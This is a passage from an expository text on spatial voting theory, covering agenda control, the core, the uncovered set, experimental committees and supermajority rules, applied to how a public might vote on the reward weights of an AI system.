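But looking ahead doesn't always protect voters. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, study a setter who does not announce the agenda in advance. In each of a fixed number of rounds, the setter proposes an option, and the voters choose between it and the one in force. The setter has no vote and cannot commit to future proposals. Their example has three voters and four options, w, x, y and z.

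| Person | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Agenda setter | w, x, y, z |
| Voter 1 | z, w, x, y |
| Voter 2 | x, y, z, w |
| Voter 3 | y, z, w, x |

If z is in force at the start and there are three rounds, the outcome is w, although all three voters prefer z to w. This follows by working backwards from the last round, when the setter proposes her favourite among the options that a majority prefers to the one in force. Her proposal replaces z with y, y with x, or x with w.

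With two rounds left and z in force, the setter proposes y. The final outcome is x if the voters accept and y if they reject. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so they accept. If y is in force with two rounds left, the setter proposes x. The final outcome is then w if the voters accept and x if they reject. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they accept.

In the first round, the setter proposes y. Accepting it leads to w and rejecting it leads to x, so voters 1 and 3 accept it. The voters cannot agree to keep z, because everybody knows that in the last round voters 2 and 3 would vote to replace it with y.

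Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite option or comes as close to it as she likes from any starting point if and only if, for every other option, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. With an odd number of voters and Euclidean preferences in three or more dimensions, this condition holds for nearly all positions of the ideal points. On a plane, it fails if the setter's ideal point is outside the convex hull of the voters' ideal points.

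A chair who wants (13,3) therefore can't be sure of getting it from the committee of three if the members look ahead. But the chair could add a third setting to the vote, such as the length of the system's answers, even if they are already the length the chair prefers. The condition then holds unless the ideal points of the chair and the three members lie on one plane. A developer who wants a public vote to end at a particular objective could do the same.

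The setter has even more power if her proposals can also shift payments or other benefits between people. Ali and colleagues show that she then needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, to get exactly what she wants under a q-rule without a veto. This bound equals the rule's Nakamura number, apparently because in each round she can take benefits from a group too small to block her.

These results depend on a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the setter's power is severely limited when negotiations can continue indefinitely. Someone who controls the agenda for an AI objective would therefore have a reason to set a date for the final vote.

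### Votes that lead to the core

When a core exists, votes cannot wander in this way. Suppose a committee has an even number of members with Euclidean preferences, and its only core point is in the interior of the space and is nobody's ideal point. The members then form pairs whose ideal points lie on opposite sides of the core, as the previous section explained. Any majority includes both members of at least one pair. If both prefer y to x, every point on the segment between their ideal points is nearer to y than to x, including the core. Every successful vote therefore moves the committee's choice closer to the core.

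This does not guarantee that the committee ever reaches the core, since some points tie with it and each step could be smaller than the last. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, prove that from any starting point, a finite sequence of majority votes reaches the core exactly. They assume sincere voting, at least four voters, and no three ideal points on one line.

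Their proof also uses mirror images. If x is reflected across the line through one pair's ideal points, both members of that pair vote for any point between x and its mirror image over x. At least one member of every other pair does too, which is enough for a majority. For example, the committee of four from the previous section cannot move directly from (2,0) to its core at (2,2), but it can move to (3,1), the nearest point on the line through (4,0) and (0,4). Three members then vote for (2,2) over (3,1), so the committee reaches the core in two votes.

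This works so quickly because the lines through the two pairs cross at right angles. Otherwise, moving back and forth between the lines brings the committee closer to the core without reaching it. In that case, Bhattacharya and Ciardiello reflect the point across the two lines in turn, which moves it around the core at an almost constant distance. The points that the core does not beat form separate regions that meet only at the core, so a path around it must cross a gap between them, where the core wins the next vote. If only part of the space is available, some mirror images may lie outside it, so they first use the back-and-forth moves to bring the committee close enough to the core.

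The core is the only point that no majority will vote to leave, but a committee reaches it only if someone chooses the right proposals, and the proof doesn't show that ordinary committees will. If a slight change in preferences destroys the core, McKelvey's theorem applies, but the yolk is still small, so each vote can move the committee only a little farther from the yolk's center.

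## Where voting settles when there is no core

Legislatures and committees are much steadier than the theorems about cycles suggest. If almost every vote in two or more dimensions has an empty core, and a chain of votes can then lead anywhere, legislatures should keep overturning their own decisions. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in his 1981 article "Why So Much Stability". Some answers depend on procedure, such as a rule that members vote on one dimension at a time. Others depend only on the voters' preferences, and identify a region where majority rule tends to keep the outcome, even though every point in the region loses to some other point.

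### The uncovered set

Nicholas Miller proposed the uncovered set in 1980, and McKelvey applied it to spatial voting in 1986. The set consists of the points that no other point covers, where x covers y if x beats both y and everything that y beats. If x covers y and there are no ties, anything that beats x also beats y. The uncovered set is never empty, and if one point beats all the others, it contains only that point.

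An uncovered point x can replace any other point y in at most two votes. Otherwise, y would beat x and everything x beats, so y would cover x. Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017), in *The uncovered set and its applications*, infer that supporters of an uncovered point can get it adopted with a short agenda and defend it against proposals from outside the set. Miller showed that voters who look ahead choose a point in the uncovered set under the usual amendment procedure, and that two candidates who care only about winning take positions in it.

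In the committee of three, A's ideal point is (0,0), B's is (4,0) and C's is (0,4). The setting (2,1) covers B's ideal point, because A and C both prefer (2,1) to (4,0), and any setting that beats (2,1) also beats (4,0).

- If A and C vote for z, they also prefer it to (4,0).
- If A and B vote for z, it is within 2.24 of both their ideal points, and every such setting is at most 5.39 from C's. Since (4,0) is 5.66 from C's ideal point and 4 from A's, A and C both prefer z to (4,0).
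- If B and C vote for z, it is at most 3.61 from the ideal points of both A and C, so A and C again prefer it to (4,0).

Everything that beats (2,1) therefore beats (4,0) as well.

No setting covers A's ideal point, (0,0). A setting needs the votes of B and C to beat (0,0), so it must have positive values on both scales. Its mirror image across the line AB is farther from C's ideal point than (0,0) is, so A and C prefer (0,0) to the image. But the setting doesn't beat its mirror image, because A and B are indifferent between the two, so it fails to beat something that (0,0) beats.

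The same method shows that, in the rest of the triangle, only a small tip at B and another at C are covered, each extending about 0.42 along the sides. Any setting outside the triangle is covered by one that is closer to all three ideal points. The uncovered set is therefore more than 98% of the triangle, and it excludes little beyond what the three members would reject unanimously.

### The yolk and the size of the electorate

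The uncovered set usually shrinks relative to the spread of voters' ideal points as more people vote, because its size depends on the yolk, the smallest circle that meets every median line, and the yolk usually shrinks too. McKelvey proved that every uncovered point is within 4r of the yolk's centre, where r is the yolk's radius. Miller computed many examples and found that the set's boundary is generally 2r to 2.5r from the centre. In the committee of three, A's ideal point is 1.4r from the centre and B's is 2.6r.

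The centre of the yolk is a generalised median, and Grofman and Feld show that no single vote can move the outcome from there by more than twice the yolk's radius (2r), which is 2.34 in the committee of three. When voters' ideal points are evenly spaced around a circle, the yolk's radius is 50% of the circle's with three voters, 31% with five and 17% with nine.

Real voters are not evenly spaced, but a similar result holds for random samples. Miller cites a proof that the expected radius of the yolk approaches zero as the sample grows, provided that the ideal points come from a distribution with a suitable centre. In simulations, the radius starts to shrink at about a dozen voters, and with several hundred it is about a quarter of its size for most small groups. After that, it is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so quadrupling the number of voters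 roughly halves the radius.

Clustering can prevent this. Miller draws 435 ideal points in two camps of 218 and 217, much like the parties in the US House of Representatives. The yolk is large and lies against the inner edge of the larger camp instead of midway between the two. If one person moves from the larger camp to the smaller, the yolk jumps to the other side. A public vote on how readily an AI system should give political opinions could have this problem if the public splits into two nearly equal camps.

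Another candidate for the centre is the strong point, the point beaten by the smallest area of other points. In the committee of three it is (1,1), close to the centre of the yolk. Bianco and colleagues suggest that a committee might stop near the strong point because few proposals could defeat it, and finding one may take more effort than the members' gain would justify.

### The smallest majority against

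In 1977, Gerald Kramer studied a different solution, the minimax points, which are the points whose strongest challenger would get the fewest votes. If a core exists, its points are the minimax points. If not, the minimax points are the first that would form a core if the number of votes required to win rose one at a time.

This doesn't help the committee of three, because every setting in the triangle can lose by two votes to one and none can lose unanimously. In larger groups it can single out one point. Of the 100 people who choose weights for three qualities, 34 want only helpfulness, 33 only harmlessness and 33 only humour. The objective with all its weight on helpfulness can lose by at most 66 votes to 34, while every other objective can lose with at least 67 votes against it. The minimax point here is a corner of the triangle, so a minimax point need not be central.

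In Miller's examples with 435 voters, there is some point that no alternative can get more than 229 votes against, or about 53%. This is true both for the electorate without clusters and for the one with two camps, even though the yolk is much larger in the second.

Kramer imagined two parties taking turns, each proposing whatever would win the most votes against the other's last proposal, and proved that their proposals converge on the minimax points. Tovey (1992), in *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*, points out two weaknesses. Everybody who prefers a new proposal y to the last proposal x also prefers the point halfway between them to x, so a party can win just as many votes with a tiny step, and the proposals may never move far. And if a party proposes a minimax point, the next proposal moves away from it.

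### Resistance to small changes

Tovey's own explanation of stability is that people support a proposal only if it is closer to their ideal point than the one in force by more than some distance e. If e is larger than the yolk's radius r, the centre of the yolk cannot lose. If e is more than 2r, there are no cycles, and any series of successful proposals that starts at distance d from the centre ends after at most (d − r)/(e − 2r) votes, rounded up.

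The committee of seven with the slightly displaced member has a yolk with a radius of about 0.25. If its members ignore gains of up to 1, a series of successful proposals that starts 5 units from the centre must end within ten votes. For the same guarantee against cycles, the committee of three would need a threshold above 2.34, which is more than half the distance between A and B. Tovey assumes that people vote without looking ahead, and he regards this assumption as a significant weakness.

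Tullock suggested in 1967 that each proposal should differ from the last by some minimum distance. Tovey shows that this is less effective. If the minimum is more than twice the yolk's radius, the centre of the yolk cannot lose, but points far from the centre can still form cycles, because the steps between them can be arbitrarily large.

### Committees in the laboratory

These solutions are hard to test on real legislatures because we can't observe the members' ideal points. Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott avoided the problem by assigning preferences. Palfrey's *Experiments in Political Economy* (2014) describes their 65 committees of five people. The options were points on a blackboard, and each member's payment depended on the final point and was highest at that member's ideal point. The subjects could not tell one another how much money they stood to earn.

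Each meeting began at a point that paid everybody badly. Any member could propose another point, which replaced the current one if a majority voted for it. The meeting ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

In 50 of the committees, the ideal points were arranged to produce a core. Only 10 chose it exactly (7 of 40 with one set of preferences and 3 of 10 with another), but the outcomes clustered around it. With the second set, the core was at (61,69) and the average outcome was (60,72).

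For the other 15 committees, Fiorina and Plott moved one ideal point a short distance, which left the core empty. The outcomes still clustered in much the same way, with no sign of spreading over the whole board. Their variance was less than half that of outcomes from committees that had a core but received low payments. Payment levels may explain part of this difference, because outcomes from committees with a core also scattered much less when payments were high.

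We would expect this from the size of the yolk, because moving one ideal point slightly makes the yolk only slightly larger. The experiment therefore tested electorates that almost had a core, and its results don't show how a group like the committee of three, whose yolk fills more than half of the triangle, would behave.

A committee's outcome also depends on when the meeting ends. Earlier experimenters ended a meeting as soon as one proposal had defeated five others. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* reports that this rule would have changed 17 of the 40 outcomes in the largest group of committees, if the members had otherwise behaved the same way.

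Plott later got similar results with committees of 23 to 45 members, but in other experiments the core wasn't the only thing that mattered. Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook concluded in *Experiments on the Core* (1981) that whether a core exists does not by itself determine what committees choose. Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller had committees choose from a short list of options in which the core and the fairest outcome differed. Eight of ten chose the fairest outcome, and two chose the core.

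Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein offered an explanation that doesn't involve fairness. Like Tovey, they assumed that people ignore gains below some threshold. They estimated the threshold from their own experiment and applied it to the Eavey and Miller committees. Only two outcomes were stable at that threshold, the core and the fair one. Under either explanation, the sizes of people's gains matter as well as their rankings, but the core, the uncovered set and the minimax points depend only on rankings.

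Making change costly doesn't always lead to more predictable outcomes either. When Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson charged every committee member a fixed sum each time a proposal succeeded, outcomes were more scattered than without the charge, and some committees never left the bad starting point. The cost of retraining a model could likewise keep a poor objective in force.

Most of these committees made a single decision. Jan Sauermann had committees with fixed preferences decide repeatedly, using two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), he reports that outcomes moved away from the core during the experiment. An empty core again had no noticeable effect on behaviour. These results weaken the evidence that committees choose outcomes in the core more than the evidence that their outcomes are stable. They matter for AI objectives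 because a group might revise those objectives many times.

### Testing the uncovered set

Fiorina and Plott compared their results with 16 theories, none of which accounted well for the 15 committees without a core. The uncovered set was not among the theories because Miller proposed it two years later, and for a long time nobody could calculate it except in simple cases. Bianco and colleagues calculated it by dividing the plane into a grid and using a computer to check whether each point could beat every other in one or two steps. In *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used* (2006), they reanalysed the old experiments. Of the 15 outcomes, 12 were inside the uncovered set and another was very close to its edge.

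Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008) then ran new experiments, reported in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*. Groups of five could exchange unlimited anonymous messages by computer. Groups of 35 used pencil and paper, and the researchers restricted or banned communication. A randomly chosen member made each proposal. The researchers used two arrangements of ideal points for each group size and moved some of the points to see whether outcomes would follow the uncovered set.

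| Group | Sessions | Outcomes inside the uncovered set | Inside or within one grid unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, first arrangement | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 members, second arrangement | 28 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 members, first arrangement | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 members, second arrangement | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The second row is better evidence for the uncovered set than the perfect score in the first. In the first row, the uncovered set made up about 64% of the Pareto set (the points where no change would make everybody better off), so outcomes scattered at random over the Pareto set would have landed in it about 18 times. In the second row it made up only 18%, and chance would give about five hits instead of 17. In the groups of 35, fewer than half of the outcomes were inside the uncovered set. Overall, 63% were inside and 76% were inside or close, which is a good result for a theory with no adjustable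 parameters but doesn't justify the word "overwhelmingly" in the paper's abstract.

The same research group also found that more outcomes fell on the sides of the strong point where more of the uncovered set lay. If members simply settled near the strong point, outcomes should have been equally common in every direction from it.

Palfrey accepts that the uncovered set accounts for the results of many older experiments but objects that, without a core, it is often a large part of the Pareto set. In a later experiment, described in the University of Cologne's *New article in Journal of Experimental Political Science*, Sauermann varied how fair the available points were while keeping the uncovered set in the same place. He argues that outcomes depend on people's concern for one another as well as on the strategic voting that the uncovered set assumes. If he is right, the uncovered set may owe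 some of its success to committees that ended near the centre because it seemed fair.

### From five paid members to a public vote

Laboratory committees are good for showing cause and effect because the experimenters choose the ideal points. They know whether a core exists, and they can move one member's ideal point and see what happens. Experiments have shown repeatedly that small groups without a core don't wander over the whole space when anyone can make proposals and nobody is trying to steer them. These results are not evidence against McKelvey's theorem, since nobody in these committees controlled the agenda.

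Members of the laboratory committees could look up what each point would pay them, but people voting on the weights of reward functions may not know how a change from 0.3 to 0.4 would affect an AI system's answers. They may also change their minds once they see the result. Everybody in a group of five can make proposals and reply to them, but few people in an electorate of a million could. Group size or restricted communication may matter, since the groups of 35 had lower scores.

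The effect of higher stakes is also uncertain. Higher payments reduced the scatter of outcomes in Fiorina and Plott's committees, but even the high payments were small compared with what people might have at stake in how a widely used AI system behaves. Someone with a lot to gain could also spend money to organise a majority, which nobody could do in the laboratory.

Language models can simulate larger electorates cheaply. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), 77 agents based on GPT-4o represented the community areas of Chicago and voted on transport policies. The same policy won under ranked-choice voting and two forms of approval voting. But the agents voted independently on a fixed list and made no proposals, so the result doesn't show whether they would cycle or settle. A closer test would give each agent an ideal point and let the agents make proposals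 and adjourn, as Fiorina and Plott's subjects did, though people might still behave differently from the agents.

Fiorina and Plott took seriously the objection that laboratories are artificial, and thought the only convincing reply would be laboratory findings that proved useful outside. Bianco and colleagues report one attempt at this, using three debates in the US Senate. They estimated the senators' ideal points in two dimensions and found that the outcomes of votes on amendments moved quickly into the uncovered set and that the final bills were inside it. In the 1974 debate on school funding and busing, the Democratic leadership's bill began well outside the set, and the Senate amended it until it was inside.

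A supermajority requirement could also explain where the 1974 bill ended up. Bianco and colleagues found that the uncovered set overlapped substantially with the core under a rule that needs 60% of the votes. Ending a debate in 1974 took two thirds of the senators voting, and the core under that stricter rule would be at least as large. Bianco and colleagues prefer the uncovered set because the Senate kept passing amendments, which should rarely succeed if the starting point is in a core. But the leadership's bill may have started outside that core too.

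## Supermajorities and assumptions about the electorate

Greenberg's bound holds for every electorate, even one whose members' ideal points are the corners of a simplex, so with enough dimensions it requires near-unanimity. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, point out that constitutions and corporate charters rarely require more than 70% of the votes, although an election often involves dozens of issues. One explanation is that real electorates are less divided than the worst case. A group that knows something about its members' preferences may be able to guarantee a core with a much lower voting threshold.

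### The mean voter

In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff (1988) showed that, under two assumptions, requiring 64% of the votes guarantees a nonempty core in any number of dimensions. One assumption is about each voter's preferences, and the other is about how voters are distributed. They describe these assumptions as a form of social consensus.

Preferences must be intermediate, a condition that the economist Jean-Michel Grandmont introduced in 1978. Under this condition, if two voters both prefer y to x, so does anyone whose tastes are a weighted average of theirs. For any two options, a straight cut through the space of tastes therefore separates the voters who prefer one from those who prefer the other. Euclidean preferences meet this condition, because the cut is the perpendicular bisector of the line segment joining the two options.

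The distribution of voters must have no gaps or separate peaks. In their 1988 paper, Caplin and Nalebuff assumed that the density of voters is a concave function over a convex region. They later weakened this condition, requiring only that the logarithm of the density be concave. Along any straight line, the density can then rise and fall, but it cannot rise again after falling. The bell curve meets this condition, as does an even spread over any convex region.

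Under these assumptions, no proposal can win more than 1 − 1/e of the votes, about 63.2%, against the ideal point of the mean voter, whose tastes are the average of everybody's. If the voters are spread evenly over a convex region with d dimensions, the limit is lower:

1 − (d/(d + 1))^d

| Dimensions | Greenberg's bound | Limit for an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
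| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 63.0% |

With 100 dimensions, a rule that guarantees a core for every electorate lets 1% of the voters block a change, while under the 64% rule it takes more than 36%. The limit for a concave density of voters is the same as for an even spread in one more dimension, so a concave density in two dimensions has a limit of 57.8%.

### How lopsided a cut through the mean can be

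Voters who prefer a proposal y to the mean m are on y's side of the bisector between the two points. They stay on that side if we shift the bisector to pass through m. The share of voters who oppose m therefore cannot exceed the largest share on one side of a cut through m.

Suppose the ideal points are spread evenly over a convex region of a plane, and draw a line through their mean. We want to know how small the smaller part can be. Because the region is convex, its width, measured parallel to the line, is a concave function of the distance from the line. Replace the smaller part with a triangle of the same area whose base is the segment of the line inside the region. A triangle tapers steadily to a point, so it reaches at least as far from the line as the original part. The replacement therefore moves the mean towards the smaller part or leaves it where it was.

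Next, extend the two sides of the triangle across the cut until the larger part also has its old area. The extended triangle is at least as wide as the region was at the same distance from the cut, so it needs no more length to hold the same area. This again either moves the mean towards the smaller part or leaves it in place. We now have one large triangle whose mean lies on the cut or between the cut and the tip.

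A line through a triangle's mean, parallel to the base, cuts off a smaller triangle with two thirds of the height and width, and so 4/9 of the area. The cut is no closer to the tip than this line, so the part containing the tip has at least 4/9 of the voters and the other part has at most 5/9, or 55.6%.

In d dimensions, a cone replaces the triangle, and the (d − 1)th root of each slice's volume replaces the width. The cone's mean is d/(d + 1) of the way from the tip to the base, so a cut through the mean parallel to the base leaves (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume on the tip's side. This fraction falls towards 1/e as d grows. Caplin and Nalebuff use a theorem by András Prékopa and Christer Borell to extend the argument to uneven distributions. If the logarithm of the density of voters is concave, so is the logarithm of the number of voters on each slice parallel to the cut, which reduces even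 a hundred-dimensional problem to one dimension.

The triangle in this proof could be the triangle of weights for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. If the public's ideal weights are spread evenly over it, the mean gives each quality a third. The strongest challenge to the mean slightly reduces one weight, say humour, and divides the amount removed equally between the other two. The 5/9 of the public who want less than a third for humour vote for it. The blocs of 34, 33 and 33 people from the earlier example have almost the same mean, but 67 of those 100 people vote for the same proposal.

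### When people judge the trained system

The assumption about preferences may suit AI objectives better than the Euclidean one. Suppose that people judge a trained system by the same reward functions that the developer uses, but each with their own weights. A person's rating of the system is then the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight that person gives it. Each person prefers the system they rate higher, so for any two systems, a hyperplane in the space of weights separates the people who prefer one from the people who prefer the other.

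This remains true if a small change in the training weights changes the system's behaviour abruptly, or if everybody subtracts the same penalty for departing from a reference model. If training maximises the weighted sum, each voter's favourite is the system trained with their own weights, and the mean voter's favourite is the one trained with the average weights. At most 63.2% of the voters would agree to replace that system, provided that their weights have a suitable distribution. The argument fails if people care about something that none of the reward functions measures.

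### Two distant camps

A population split into two distant camps violates the condition on the distribution, because no voters lie in the gap between them. The mean may fall in this gap.

Suppose two thirds of the public want a cautious system that seldom gives political opinions, and one third want the opposite. Each camp's preferred settings are spread evenly over a small disc, and the discs are far apart. The mean lies a third of the way from the larger camp to the smaller one, so everyone in the larger camp votes to move the system towards their own disc. A setting at the centre of the larger camp does no better, because the smaller camp and almost half of the larger one, together about two thirds of the public, can agree on a change. Every other setting can be beaten by a majority at least that large. The 64% rule therefore has no core here, and the required majority goes back up to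 two thirds, Greenberg's figure for two dimensions.

The sizes of the camps matter more than the gap between them. If the split is 55 to 45, the larger camp can defeat the mean, but only with 55% of the votes, which is less than the limit for an even spread. This fits Miller's electorate of two almost equal camps, in which one point never has more than about 53% of the votes against it. If the split is 90 to 10, 90% of the voters want to leave the mean, but at most 55% can agree on any change from the centre of the larger camp. A 56% rule therefore has a core, which includes that centre but not the mean voter's favourite.

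The organisers of a vote could therefore check whether voters fall into camps before relying on a 64% rule. Questions about political opinions seem more likely to divide voters this way than questions about, say, the length of answers.

### Large random electorates

Caplin and Nalebuff describe the electorate as a continuous distribution, as if it had infinitely many members. Tovey (2010), in *A critique of distributional analysis in the spatial model*, warns that the properties of finite electorates do not always approach those of infinite ones as they grow.

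Suppose that an infinite electorate is split exactly into quarters, with each quarter's ideal point at a different corner of a square. Under majority rule, the centre of the square is in the core. Now let 100 people vote, with 26, 25, 25 and 24 at the corners, in that order around the square. The first two groups together have 51 votes, and the core is empty. Adding voters would not help, because exact equality becomes less likely. A small supermajority does help. If a change needs 52 votes, no two groups can win alone, and the centre is in the core again. *The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk* (Tovey, 1990) uses the same square, with sides of length 1, to show that the yolk of a random sample need not approach that of the population. The population's yolk has a radius of 0.5, but the radius for large samples is usually close to 0.29.

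Schofield and Tovey (1992) studied random electorates under supermajority rules in *Probability and Convergence for Supramajority rule with Euclidean Preferences*. According to Saari, they gave conditions under which the probability that a core exists tends to one as the number of voters grows. This happens because, in a large enough sample, the share of voters on each side of every possible cut is close to the share in the population. If no cut through the population's mean has more than 60% on one side, a rule that requires 61% will almost certainly have a core once the sample is large enough.

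Majority rule does not benefit in the same way. Under Saari's dimension limits, a majority core on a plane can survive small changes in voters' preferences if the number of voters is even. However, *The Instability of Instability* (Tovey 1991) shows that electorates with a core are rare. With 22 voters drawn at random, the probability of a core is below 1%.

Saari objects that a limit result applies only to some unspecified, very large number of voters. This is a serious restriction when there are many dimensions. Suppose 101 people vote on an objective with 100 dimensions. Unless their ideal points happen to lie in a flatter space, they are the corners of a simplex, whatever distribution they came from. For every point, some group of 100 can then agree to leave it, so only unanimity gives a core. By Saari's limits, 100 voters under a 64-vote rule almost never have a core above 28 dimensions,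 at least if their preferences are Euclidean. At the same 64% threshold, a core in 100 dimensions can survive small changes in preferences only if there are at least about 350 voters, and even then few electorates may have one. Caplin and Nalebuff's theorem is therefore more useful for a large public vote than for a board.

Crès and Ünver instead make an assumption about the proposals. They start from Greenberg's worst case and let candidates' platforms vary only along a few ideological dimensions chosen at random. As the number of issues grows, the mean voter almost surely becomes the only point that is stable under simple majority rule. If proposals for an AI objective differ along only a few dimensions, even a very divided electorate may have a core among the proposals that can reach a vote.

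### Voters who ignore small improvements

A large electorate, like a committee, can be stable under simple majority rule if voters ignore gains below some threshold. Tovey's 1991 paper shows that if the population has a centre, meaning that less than half of the population lies on the far side of any cut that misses the centre, the probability of a stable point tends to one as the electorate grows. This holds in any number of dimensions and for any threshold above zero. Without a centre, the threshold must be larger than the radius of the population's yolk.

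*Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* (Crès and Tvede 2025) proves a result that does not depend on how the voters are distributed. Non-ordered preferences are incomplete, meaning that a voter may be unable to compare two options, or intransitive. Crès and Tvede use an angle, α, to measure how far preferences depart from the usual kind. For every point x, all the points that a voter would support in place of x must lie in a cone with its tip at x, and α is the angle between the cone's axis and its side. For Euclidean preferences α is 90 degrees, because a voter supports small steps at less than 90 degrees to the direction of the ideal point. If α is smaller, voters support only changes that lead more directly towards what they want.

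The theorem guarantees a stable point under simple majority rule, in d dimensions, if

α < arcsin √((d + 1)/(2d))

The limit is 90 degrees in one dimension, 60 in two and 54.7 in three. It never falls below 45 degrees, so an angle smaller than that is enough in any number of dimensions.

The proof starts from the fact that any two majorities share a member. If y and z both beat x, some voter prefers both of them to x, so the directions from x to y and to z are less than 2α apart. On a plane with α below 60 degrees, any two directions in which a majority would move are therefore less than 120 degrees apart. Such directions cannot surround x, because among any three directions that surround a point, two are at least 120 degrees apart. So x is never in the convex hull of the points that beat it, and a fixed-point theorem gives a stable point, as in the proof for convex preferences. In higher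 dimensions, Heinrich Jung's theorem about the smallest ball that contains a set of points replaces the 120-degree argument.

In Crès and Tvede's example, three voters on a plane have a stable point at α = 60 degrees. It is the Fermat point, which minimises the sum of the distances to the three ideal points. For the committee of three in the first section, this point is about (0.85, 0.85). The directions from it to the three ideal points are 120 degrees apart, so the members' cones meet only at their edges and no two members support the same change.

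These angles can arise if people support a change only when it shortens the distance to their ideal point by some minimum percentage. An angle of 60 degrees corresponds to about 13%, and 45 degrees to about 29%. Someone whose ideal point is 10 units from the current objective would need to gain 1.3 or 2.9 units. These thresholds are large, but much smaller ones are enough for random electorates. If the ideal points come from an even spread over a sphere with very many dimensions, the average ideal point is stable among 100 voters if α is below 84.3 degrees, which corresponds to ignoring gains of less than about 0.5%. In so many dimensions, the voters' directions from the centre are almost at right angles to one another, so a proposal that pleases 51 people is a compromise that brings none of them much closer to their ideal point.

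In this model, undecided people count as votes for the status quo, so it resembles a supermajority rule. Crès and Tvede also prove a version in which the undecided abstain, but it assumes that anyone undecided about a change would support half of that change. This assumption excludes people who ignore small gains.

The organisers may instead be the ones who are uncertain. Martin and colleagues imagine a planner who knows each ideal point only within some margin of error and replaces x with y only if y would win wherever the ideal points lie within that margin. Under majority rule with Euclidean preferences, a stable point then exists exactly when the margin is at least the yolk's radius, which is about 1.17 for the committee of three. A developer who infers people's ideal weights from their past choices and acts only on clear majorities would be such a planner.

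### More stable points

If a supermajority rule has a core and preferences are Euclidean, votes cannot cycle, as Tovey shows with a short argument. Suppose that y replaces x, and let w be a core point. Everyone who voted for y has an ideal point on y's side of the bisector between x and y. If w were not on that side too, the same voters would all prefer a point a small step from w in the direction from x to y, so w would not be in the core. Every successful vote therefore brings the group closer to every core point, and nobody can use the agenda to lead the committee further and further out, the way the chair led the committee of three.

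As under majority rule, the votes may still never reach the core. Tovey can guarantee that they reach it only by requiring a minimum distance between proposals and a vote threshold slightly above the lowest one that gives a core.

A group can avoid cycles without having found something it wants. Tovey (1997), in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*, studied voters with random rankings of a list of options. When the required majority is above 50%, cycles become rare in large electorates because the group rarely prefers any option to another, which he calls a "disappointing reason".

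In the spatial model too, the core grows as the required share of votes rises. Suppose again that the public's ideal weights are spread evenly over the triangle for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and that preferences are Euclidean. If a and b are the two smallest weights in a list, any line through that list leaves at least 4ab of the triangle's area on each side. At most 1 − 4ab of the voters can therefore agree on a change, so the list is in the core if the required share is at least that high.

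| Share of votes required | Share of all possible lists that are in the core |
|---|---|
| 55.6% | Only equal weights |
| 60% | 1% |
| 66.7% | 5% |
| 75% | 16% |
| 90% | 51% |
| 99% | 92% |

Crès and Ünver note that in Greenberg's worst case, every point of the simplex becomes stable at the same threshold. Suppose 99 people form three equal blocs, each of which wants all the weight on a different quality. No list of weights is stable when a change needs 66 votes, but every list is stable when it needs 67. Under the 67-vote rule, whatever list was in force at the start therefore remains.

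### Who benefits from a high threshold

An AI system usually has an objective before anybody votes on it, because the developer has already trained it with one. A high threshold protects this status quo. Suppose the default is the set of weights from the first section, 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for harmlessness and 0.2 for humour. If the public is spread evenly over the triangle, almost 76% of voters can agree on a change. The right proposal would therefore replace the default under a 60% rule, but no proposal could under an 80% rule. A developer who chooses both the default and the threshold can decide most of the outcome in advance.

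There are good reasons to accept some of this. Each new objective may mean training a new model, and people who build products on a system need to know how it will behave next year. A high threshold also protects minorities. If a change needs 67 of 100 votes, any 34 people can keep a safeguard that the other 66 want to remove. People are also often unsure how new weights will affect the system's answers, so it is reasonable to require more than a narrow majority before changing weights that work.

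But the protection covers only minorities who like the default. If the existing objective harms 34 people, they need 33 others to change it, and with only 32 it stays in place indefinitely. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* describes an argument against supermajority rules based on Kenneth May's theorem that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. Supermajority rules treat all voters alike, as one condition requires, but they violate neutrality, which requires treating both outcomes alike. There is less reason to demand neutrality when change is disruptive, but a developer's first choice of weights doesn't deserve special treatment just because it came first.

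Entrenchment can also increase without any change in the rules. Dixon and Holden (2009) argue that the United States Constitution has become harder to amend because the bodies that vote on amendments have grown. The original rules required two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the state legislatures. They calculate that thresholds of 53% of the House, 59% of the Senate and 62% of the state legislatures would be equally strict today. Much of this is due to chance, because a small group is more likely than a large one to contain an unusually high share of supporters. If each person independently favours a change with a probability of 60%, a panel of 12 reaches two thirds about 44% of the time, but a group of 1,000 does so less than once in 50,000 votes. A threshold that suited a pilot panel could therefore make a developer's default almost permanent in a public vote.

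A group can reduce the developer's advantage by choosing the starting objective itself and applying the high threshold only afterwards. Under Caplin and Nalebuff's conditions, the average of the members' ideal points would be a natural choice, because a 64% rule would then protect a central objective. Letting each objective expire after a fixed term has only a limited effect, because some default must apply if no proposal gets enough votes, and the threshold then protects that default.

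## How many dimensions AI objectives have

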